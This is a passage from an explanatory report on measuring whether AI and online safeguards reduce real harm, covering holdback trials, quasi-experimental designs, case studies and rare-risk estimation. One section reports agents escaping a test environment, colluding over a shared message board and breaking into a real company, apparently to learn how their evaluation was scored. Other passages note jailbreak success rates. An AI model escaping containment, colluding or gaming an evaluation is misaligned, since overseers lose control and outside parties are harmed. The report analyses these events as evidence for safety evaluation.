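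Contact between the groups can make a safeguard look less useful than it is. For example, a user who learns about a helpline from the safeguard may tell a friend in the other group. But a small trial can also make a safeguard look more useful than it is. If only 1% of users face a new filter, few people will look for a way round it. Once everyone faces it, someone will find one and post it online.

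Displacement can be even more misleading. Suppose a company blocks fraud scripts for half its users, and each half includes 100 scammers who would cheat one person each. The block stops 40 scammers in the protected half, but 20 of them open new accounts that are assigned to the unprotected half. The protected half now has 60 victims and the unprotected half has 120. The safeguard appears to halve fraud, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 180. The company can reduce this problem by recognising returning scammers from their devices or payment details and keeping them in their original group. Victim surveys or bank records can catch harm that moves to other companies.

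Finally, users can usually see a safeguard, so they may report feeling safer just because they expect it to help. This is a serious problem if the outcome is measured by questionnaire, but much less so if it is measured by hospital admissions.

### Three studies that come close

Published trials that randomise a safeguard and then measure harm are hard to find. The nearest example is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population, and each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions, including whether they emphasised safety. About 95% of participants answered questions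 again two to three weeks later.

Three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, but no different at follow-up. The safety instructions had no detectable effect on harmful advice or wellbeing. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the end.

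This result is weak evidence about whether safety instructions protect people. A separate filter checked every message in every group and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them. Even without the filter, only 22 participants would have received a potentially harmful message, so the instructions had almost nothing to prevent. The trial was also too small, and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many people they needed. About 1,000 people with follow-up data received each type of instruction. Groups of that size could reliably detect a fall in the share of people getting worse only if it dropped from 7% to about 4%. Detecting a 10% relative reduction would have required about 21,000 people per group. The participants were also members of the general public having a single conversation, whereas the gravest concerns are about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

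In a longer trial, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

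That finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomised how people talked to the chatbot and what about, but people chose for themselves how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may talk more. Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, but everybody used a chatbot, so the time of year could have caused the drop. Voice was assigned at random, and its users seemed less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But voice had led people to spend more time, and adjusting for something that the treatment changes can undo the benefit of randomising. To learn whether limiting use helps, a company would have to randomise the limit, for example by giving ChatGPT's break reminders to only half of its users.

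The third study tested a safeguard that the chatbot's developer does not control. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check a chatbot's replies and flag problems such as overconfidence or flattery. For the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to the 45 participants, and in the second week it displayed the flags. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of possible harms.

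Their behaviour changed much less. After a flagged reply, people asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the flags were hidden and 10.8% of the time when they were visible, a difference that chance could explain. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week. One participant felt more comfortable trusting replies that the tool had not flagged, which could do harm when the tool misses something. Nobody measured harm. Every participant also had the hidden week first, so something other than the flags could have caused any change between the weeks. The researchers could have avoided this by showing or hiding each flag at random. With about 2,000 flagged replies, they would have had a randomised experiment on immediate reactions, though 45 people would still be far too few to study injuries.

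### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines meant to prevent many of these weaknesses. They are based on five questions: whether the trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, who else the result applies to, how strong the statistics are, and whether outsiders can check the work. The guidelines are for trials that compare people with and without access to AI, but most also make sense for trials of a safeguard.

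Before the trial, researchers should publish a plan that names one main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They should collect information about participants before randomising them, and randomise whole groups instead of individuals if participants are likely to influence each other. During the trial, they should keep the model version the same and track who actually receives the AI. Their main analysis should count everyone in the trial arm they were assigned to. They should look for harms in both arms with the same questions, and treat a higher dropout rate in one arm as a possible sign of harm. They should also disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, and who had the final say over the design and publication.

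Some of the advice needs adapting for rare harms. The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which would raise the first figure in the sample-size table from 320,000 to about 530,000. They allow a looser level for trials with a published plan and more than 1,000 people per group, which would cover any trial in that table. They also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists, which leads to a trial with a few hundred people. A trial that size may be fine for test scores, but it would be far too small to detect a 10% cut in a harm that affects 5 in 1,000 people, which is an effect of only 0.007 standard deviations.

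According to the document, nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research. They are still a useful checklist. For example, Safety Nudges had a published plan but was not randomised, and the UK trial was randomised but had no sample-size calculation.

### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

If a safeguard works, some people in the holdback group will come to harm because the company withheld it. By the sample-size formula, a trial with two groups of equal size needs about 1,600 people in the holdback group to come to harm before it can detect a 10% cut in harm, and the safeguard would have spared about 160 of them. A company can roughly halve the 160 by giving the safeguard to nearly everyone, because a very large protected group makes up for a smaller holdback group.

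Launching an untested safeguard to everyone can be worse than running a trial, as happened with the heart drugs that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) later found to increase deaths. If a safeguard raised harm by 10%, it could injure tens of thousands of extra people a year, and without a comparison group the company might never notice. Users in a full launch would not have agreed to an experiment either.

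Medical researchers usually resolve this conflict by asking whether there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Experts have no such uncertainty about blocking sexual images of children, so a company should not withhold that block from anyone. The benefit of crisis referrals is much less certain. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI during a mental health crisis, quotes a user who was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person never called. Like 16% of respondents, they went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers regard sleep as less desirable than seeking help, but as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Such accounts can't show whether a different response would have left people safer, so randomising between two reasonable responses seems defensible,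 but giving one group no response at all is much harder to defend.

Consent is difficult at this scale. The 2026 guidelines call for ethics review, an active choice to take part, separate permission for different uses of data, and a check that people have understood. Luettgau and colleagues could get written consent from paid volunteers, but a company can't sensibly ask for consent from someone who has just mentioned suicide. It could ask users long before any crisis, for example when they open an account. Ethics committees in many countries can also waive individual consent if a study adds very little risk and would otherwise be impossible. A waiver would be hard to justify on those grounds for a trial with suicide as an outcome unless both groups kept all their existing protections. Linking health records needs its own legal basis, often explicit permission. If schools are randomised, a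 pupil who refuses to take part is still affected by the safeguard on classmates' accounts.

Equipoise can also end while a trial is running, so someone has to monitor the results. The guidelines' stopping rules mostly concern data quality, such as too many people dropping out. A safeguard trial also needs stopping rules about harm, and an independent committee to apply them, because the company has a commercial interest in the result. The committee that monitored CAST stopped the test of encainide and flecainide early because the drugs were harming patients.

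Checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If a committee checks five times and stops whenever a difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a safeguard that has no effect. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks. At the 0.1% level, for example, they would stop a trial if about 940 people had come to harm with the safeguard and 800 without it.

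Early results often exaggerate benefits, as the 11-year death figures did in the UKCTOCS ovarian screening trial, so it is risky to stop a trial early because the safeguard seems to work, even though the holdback group could then have it too. A committee could reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would require to stop for benefit. Once the trial has shown a clear benefit, the company should give the safeguard to the holdback group straight away, much as the guidelines recommend offering AI to a comparison group when a study ends.

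## Judging a safeguard that was switched on for everyone

Companies often launch a safeguard for everyone at once, usually because a law requires it or a scandal has left no time for a trial. That leaves no comparison group of users without the safeguard. An evaluator then has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without it, and every method of doing so depends on an assumption that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

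### Why harm often falls after a scandal anyway

The obvious method, comparing harm before and after the launch, can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose an image generator attracts an average of 100 complaints a week about fake nudes, and the number varies by chance between 70 and 130. Newspapers are most likely to notice the problem in a week with 130. If the company responds with a useless filter, complaints will probably return to about 100 anyway (an effect called regression to the mean), and the filter will seem to have cut them by 23%.

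Press coverage can make a safeguard look more or less effective than it is. Articles may teach curious people a new trick, so that abuse peaks just before the company acts and falls as they lose interest. But articles may also prompt more victims to complain, which can make a working filter look ineffective. An evaluator can reduce both problems by taking the baseline from well before the scandal and using a measure that doesn't depend on complaints.

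### Designs that improve on before and after

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the launch to project what would have happened without the safeguard. Suppose the weekly number of victims fell steadily from 160 to 100 over the 30 weeks before a safeguard launched, and reached 70 ten weeks after. The earlier trend of two fewer victims a week would have brought the number down to 80 by then, so the safeguard's apparent effect is a drop of 10, not the 30 that a before-and-after comparison would give. This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the launch. To test the projection, the evaluator can repeat the analysis as if the launch had happened on various earlier dates. If "effects" appear on those dates too, the method isn't reliable. This test can't detect a separate change made on launch day, such as a new model, so the evaluator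 also needs a record of everything the company changed.

Difference-in-differences compares places that have the safeguard with places that don't have it yet. Suppose a company launches a safeguard in Canada six months before Ireland. Over those months, harms per 100,000 users fall from 50 to 40 in Canada and from 48 to 44 in Ireland. Ireland's fall of 4 estimates how much Canada's rate would have fallen anyway, so the safeguard's estimated effect is the remaining 6. The method assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if they were already changing at different speeds before the launch. When there are many staggered launches, the evaluator should compare each new country only with countries that don't have the safeguard yet. A country that launched earlier may still be improving because of the safeguard, which would make the newer launch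 look less effective than it is.

When a safeguard applies only below a certain age, an evaluator can compare people just under the limit with people just over it. If the limit is 16, a teenager one month short of it is much like one who turned 16 last month, so a sudden jump in harm at that age probably comes from the safeguard. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes at the same age and that people can't choose which side of the limit they are on. An unusually high number of users who claim to be just over the limit suggests that some have lied. The evaluator can also look for jumps at ages where no rule changes, which would suggest that the method is detecting noise.

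A synthetic control is useful when only one country, say Australia, adopts a safeguard and no other country is a good match. The evaluator looks for a weighted mix of other countries, such as 60% New Zealand and 40% Ireland, whose rate of harm closely followed Australia's for years before the launch. The gap between Australia and the mix after the launch is the estimated effect of the safeguard. This estimate is reliable only if the mix keeps following the rate Australia would have had without the safeguard, and if the safeguard doesn't affect the countries in the mix. As a check, the evaluator repeats the analysis for every other country as if it had adopted the safeguard. If several of them show gaps as large as Australia's, the Australian gap is weak evidence of an effect.

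Negative-control outcomes can expose problems in any of these designs. These are events the safeguard could not have affected but that would respond to the same outside influences as the harm being measured. For example, a chatbot's crisis response should not change how many teenagers go to hospital with broken arms. If those visits fall as much as visits for self-harm, teenagers may simply be going to hospital less. If visits for broken arms stay stable, that is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out influences that affect self-harm alone.

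### Grok's image restrictions

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were publicly asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience reports finding 1,625 requests for abusive images in a single hour on January 7, 72% of which concerned women. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

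AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the main before-and-after figures. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between December 25 and January 1, about half showed people in minimal attire. By January 13–14, the share was below 10%. The drop is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but its cause is less clear. The second sample dates from around the time of X's announcement, so the technical measures may have been only partly in place. The paywall, public outrage and users' fading interest could all have contributed. Daily figures for the whole period would have shown whether the share fell suddenly after one of the changes or had been falling all along.

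The share of images showing minimal attire is also a poor guide to their number. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images a day on X before the restrictions, and 50,000 of them showed people in minimal attire. If the paywall cut the total to 40,000 and 9% of those showed minimal attire, the number of such images would fall by 93%, to 3,600 a day. But if users who could no longer make them on X made 30,000 a day on Grok's own website instead, the combined number would be 33,600, a fall of only 33%.

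Grok's website was an easy alternative because, as CIR found, it required no login or payment after X introduced its paywall. AI Forensics found that Grok's site and app could produce images far more explicit than those made on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. It analysed 2,000 Grok conversations on January 19, and Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Grok was therefore still producing sexual images, but without a comparable sample from before the restrictions, we can't tell whether users had moved from X to Grok's site or app.

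Minimal attire is only a rough proxy for harm. It includes images of invented people and of adults who agreed to the picture, but leaves out other kinds of humiliation. For example, CIR found that some users asked Grok to make men look "gross" or to dress them as terrorists. To estimate the total harm, an evaluator would need to count the real people who appeared in abusive images without their consent on X, on Grok's site and app, and ideally on rival services too. The evaluator could use the number of harmless images, such as landscapes, as a negative control. If it fell as sharply as the number of sexualised images, people were probably just using Grok less.

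Reuters reporters tested the safeguard by giving Grok photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. The tests showed that the block often failed when someone tried to get such an image, but the number of these images on X could still have fallen sharply if far fewer people were trying. Like a benchmark score, the results don't measure how many people were victims.

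### Australia's under-16 account limits

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law is a digital safeguard rather than an AI one, although platforms use AI to estimate ages. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December.

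The number of removed accounts is not the number of children affected. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the research plan for the official evaluation, estimated that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, which would mean almost four removed accounts each. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who campaigned for such limits, and two colleagues put the number of children at 2.5 million, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* Some children had accounts on several platforms, and others may have opened new ones afterwards.

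Meta (2026) reported that it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June. By December 6 the figure was 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The increase could reflect better detection, or teenagers who signed up again and had their new accounts removed too.

eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab are following children themselves. They surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025, and returned to about a quarter of them in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives results for the 803 who were still under 16.

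| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who used Pinterest, which the law did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among children who used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

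Account ownership fell by about a fifth, while the share of children using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Many children watched without an account or used someone else's. The survey found no significant change in how often children used social media, or in their sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

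The rise in messaging and Pinterest use could be displacement, but eSafety says it could also be ordinary fluctuation. Displacement isn't always harmful either, since a child who messages friends instead of scrolling through videos may be better off. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a child who hides an account may also hide what happens on it.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes between the two surveys. The first survey took place around the end of the school year and the second during term, which probably explains why children reported doing more homework. The children were also a few months older by the second survey. If teenagers normally open more accounts as they grow up, the comparison understates the law's effect. Meta removed over 500,000 accounts before the law took effect, so some children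 may have lost theirs before answering the first survey, which would also hide part of the effect.

eSafety warns that three months is too early to judge the policy, because platforms had not yet put effective age checks in place and many of the intended benefits would take longer to appear. That is a good reason not to treat unchanged wellbeing as proof that the law has failed. It would be an equally good reason not to credit the law if wellbeing had improved.

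eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes plans for later stages of the evaluation to link children's survey answers to their school test results and to records of medical services and prescriptions. Of the 3,036 children whom researchers could ask at the start, 443 completed the permissions for school records and 283 for health records. The researchers will ask again, but a few hundred children are far too few to study a rare harm such as self-harm that needs hospital treatment. The researchers also expect to lose about half of the participants at each survey, leaving around 500 after two years.

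Because the law took effect nationwide, the evaluation has no comparison group. Its researchers plan to compare children who comply with the limits to those who don't, but the two groups probably differed before the law. eSafety accepts that the study will be better at showing whether the law contributed to a change than at proving that it caused one.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve this problem by comparing teenagers on either side of the age limit. They surveyed 436 teenagers before the law and 408 of them again about three months after it took effect. The estimated difference in daily social media use at age 16 was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The estimate was based on only 49 teenagers just under the limit and 38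 just over it. The researchers had sized the study to detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, so it was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

A rough difference-in-differences calculation from their figures gives quite a different result. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting one change from the other suggests that the law lowered daily use in the younger group by 18 percentage points. But half of that comes from an unexplained rise among older teenagers. If the rise had a cause that affected only them, such as new freedom at 16, the calculation greatly exaggerates the law's effect. The result is a reason to collect more data, but it can't replace the analysis the researchers had planned.

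The age-limit design also works poorly if the limit barely affects who has access. More than 85% of the under-16s in the study were still using restricted platforms. The regulator, eSafety, found in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. Researchers who know participants' real birth dates can still compare the right groups, but most teenagers in both groups will have access.

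Barnes and colleagues also asked teenagers whether their use of AI companions had changed since the law began. More said they had cut back (23–40%, depending on age) than said they were using them more (8–12%). This is some evidence against the fear that children who lost social media would turn to chatbots, although it relies on teenagers' own impressions of their habits.

A measure of displacement can itself be misleading. Barnes and colleagues contrast Australia's results with those in the UK, where visits to pornographic websites fell by 30–50% after age checks became compulsory. They also note that subscriptions to VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,000% in some cases. A British teenager who uses a VPN disappears from the British visitor count but may still be watching. Surveying teenagers about what they have seen would avoid that problem.

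People can look at the same Australian results and disagree about whether the law is working. Haidt and his colleagues point to the removed accounts as immediate progress, while the Education Next article, whose authors also hoped the law would work, argues that total screen time should have fallen. The first survey did not ask how many hours children spent on social media, so the evaluation can't show whether those hours fell in the first three months. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will follow young teenagers' mental health over four surveys.

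### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best-developed case of judging a live AI system by injuries without a randomised trial, although they are a product rather than a safeguard. Crashes are easier to count than most harms from chatbots, and US regulators require companies to report them. The hard part is estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

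*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They left out motorways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most, and allowed for minor crashes that people never report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

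Even the lower end of that range would be a large benefit. If the allowance for unreported crashes is too large, it could bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, but it matters much less for serious injuries, which are usually reported to the police. Waymo has since published updates covering many more miles.

One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That benchmark is right for asking whether Waymo is safer than current driving. But city officials choosing between driverless taxis and ordinary ones would want to compare Waymo with a sober professional in a new car, and the gap would probably be smaller. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and can pause the service in bad weather, and the researchers can only partly adjust for that.

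Waymo has also driven too few miles to show whether it prevents deaths. About 1.2 Americans die in crashes per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about 0.7 deaths if humans drove the same 56.7 million miles. One death or none would be unsurprising whether or not Waymo was safer. Serious injuries are a sensible proxy for now because many of the same crashes cause both, but deaths at motorway speeds could follow a different pattern.

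Crashes per mile also don't account for how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A lower crash rate should mean fewer injuries if they would have driven themselves, but if they would have taken a bus, which is very safe per passenger, driverless taxis could add crashes even with an excellent safety record. An evaluator could ask passengers how they would have travelled, or compare total injuries in cities where Waymo launched at different times.

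### How to study Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. The announcement followed lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or been harmed. The age-limit design suits this sort of change, but no published study appears to have used it to measure the ban's effect on harm.

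An evaluator could compare how often the platform's users needed hospital treatment for self-harm in the three months before and the three months after their 18th birthday. The company should identify these users from birth dates they gave before the announcement, when they had less reason to lie, and include users who later left.

Other things change at 18 too. Many teenagers leave school or home, and some move from children's to adult health services. The evaluator therefore needs the same comparison for the period before the ban. Suppose the figures looked like this:

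| Self-harm cases per 100,000 users | Three months before turning 18 | Three months after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| After the ban | 132 | 160 | 28 |

The ban would seem to have prevented 18 cases per 100,000 among users who were nearly 18. But some of them would have kept access by fooling the age check, and some adults would have lost theirs by mistake. If the ban shut out 80% of users just under 18 and 5% of those just over it, being under 18 raised the share shut out by 75 percentage points. The estimated effect on users who lost access because they were under 18 would then be 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 per 100,000. Broken arms could again serve as a negative control, and a survey could ask whether users had moved to another companion chatbot.

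The main obstacle is sample size. By the rule of thumb for randomised trials, detecting a fall from 150 to 132 would take about 740,000 users on each side of the age limit, and this design would need more. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban and said that fewer than a tenth were under 18. If those minors were spread evenly from 13 to 17, only about 100,000 would be within three months of turning 18. A study of hospital treatment would therefore have to run for years or include similar bans at other companies. A survey of distress, sleep and use of other chatbots could work with several thousand people near the limit, though it would measure proxies.

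Even a clear result would apply only to users close to 18. A 13-year-old may be more vulnerable to a companion chatbot, or more likely to have a parent who notices a problem. To learn about younger users, an evaluator could compare self-harm trends among Character.AI's users aged 13 to 15 with those among similar teenagers who used other chatbots, provided that the two groups' trends had matched before the ban.

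## Judging safeguards against rare and catastrophic harm

A study of Character.AI's ban would be difficult because serious self-harm is rare even among millions of users. Some of the harms people fear from AI are far rarer and worse, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, or AI systems escaping human control. An evaluator who insisted on counting those harms wouldn't learn that a safeguard had failed until after a disaster. A year without a disaster would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked, since most years would probably pass without one even if the safeguard was useless.

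### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard fails in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of conversations contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, of about three divided by the sample size. After 20,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, which would mean 15,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million conversations with no failures found, or 60 million if the people or software checking them miss half of the failures.

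Small tests leave wide uncertainty about success rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The paper lists the success rate of an earlier model, which failed all ten attempts, as below 5%, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%.

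The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the sample, but attackers violate that assumption by looking for weak points and trying again. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would produce that result. Even if safeguards failed only 1.5 times in 10,000 attempts, someone who automated 5,000 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through.

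### Precursors in nuclear power

Reactor meltdowns are also too rare to count. In 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the process. Plants must report certain events, and reviewers use a checklist to discard about 85% of the reports. Analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant if necessary, and estimate how likely core damage was given what had already failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and has two working backup generators, either of which would be enough. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and staff have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage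 is 1 in 100,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and reports it to Congress if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

In 2024 this process reduced 165 reports to 24 possible precursors and then to nine precursors, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the plant had filed no event report. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, but two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total risk by only about 17%, so a simple count of precursors is a poor measure of safety.

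The calculation depends on knowing how a plant works and how often its parts fail. Nobody has a comparable model of the obstacles between a chatbot's bad answer and a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in nuclear power and aviation.

AI companies could still copy other parts of the programme by agreeing on which events to report, letting inspectors look for unreported ones, and recording which defences were still working in each event. They would need to pool their reports, since a single company will have few serious events. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that even the NRC's programme mainly estimates the risk from all plants together, not from each one. In the UK, the Business, Innovation,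 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in AI regulation.

### Near misses and the accident triangle

An easier approach is to count near misses and assume that disasters will become more or less frequent as near misses do. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also reduce the serious ones at the top.

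Critics reply that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, although the site's rate of personal injuries had looked good. Preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tank from overflowing with fuel. Defenders of near-miss reporting also have a point, because a near miss is informative when the same sequence of events could have led to the disaster. For example, a forklift narrowly missing someone is evidence of the danger of being hit by one.

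The nuclear data are also evidence against a fixed ratio. Of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, 262 had a risk of core damage above 1 in a million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, left 166 of them, but raising it another tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, left only 26.

A fall in rude or mildly harmful AI answers provides almost no evidence about whether a classifier would stop someone who wanted to build a virus. A tester getting past that classifier with a harmless stand-in request would be a more informative near miss.

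### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did so during a cybersecurity evaluation in a supposedly secure environment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had used a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the agents attacked a real company, the incident was a near miss only compared with a much worse outcome.

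The incident showed that OpenAI's containment could fail. That conclusion doesn't require a comparison group, because one escape disproves a claim that agents cannot get out. The incident also showed that failures can be linked. Companies often rely on several layers of safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, together they would miss only 1 in 1,000. But agents that share information can all exploit a flaw that one of them finds. For the same reason, an evaluator can't treat 1,200 agents in contact with each other as 1,200 independent tests.

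The incident could not show how often containment fails without a count of similar evaluations that had run without an escape. It also could not show how close the agents came to causing a catastrophe, which depends on what they could have done next and which defences were left. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is very different from planning to escape human control, although agents with either aim could exploit the same weakness. Because the agents were in an internal test, the break-in provides little evidence about the refusals and classifiers that protect ordinary users.

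A UN-backed scientific panel treated the break-in as a warning about oversight and possible loss of control, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). That is a fair reading, but "unravelling" implies that safeguards are getting worse, which a single incident can't establish. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) notes that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also escaped their test environments. This is a better reason for concern, because a mistake peculiar to OpenAI would not explain escapes at other companies.

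### Measuring what people can do with AI

Uplift trials don't require anyone to wait for an attack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have AI, and the AI working alone. The last group shows whether people are adding anything or merely passing on the model's answers. The main result is a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

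If 10% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that AI has made a new group of people dangerous. Reports of U need to include the underlying success rates, because U is 5 both when success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and when it rises from 10% to 50%.

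To judge a safeguard, the trial needs another group that uses the same AI with the safeguard switched on. Suppose 14% of that group succeed. The AI then adds 4 percentage points to the 10% baseline, compared with 20 without the safeguard, so the safeguard removes 80% of the uplift. The biology trial that gave novices laboratory tasks had no such group.

Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm here, so the paper recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate (U = 5). By a standard formula, that takes about 28 people per group if the baseline success rate is 10%, but about 470 if it is 1%. The paper lists five published studies that gave their group sizes, and four of them had 25 or fewer people or teams per group. When a study finds no significant uplift, the paper recommends testing whether the result rules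 out an uplift large enough to matter.

The task is the weak point, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and instead use safe tasks that require similar skills. The paper suggests accepting a safe task if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, but its appendix suggests a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. Either standard could leave most of the variation in those results unexplained. Volunteers may also be less persistent or more skilled than a terrorist.

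### Multiplying uncertain steps

Expected-harm models try to put the pieces together. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities that each of several steps works, given that the earlier ones did. The table shows how uncertainty grows in an invented example.

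| Estimate | Low | Central | High | Running result, low to high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
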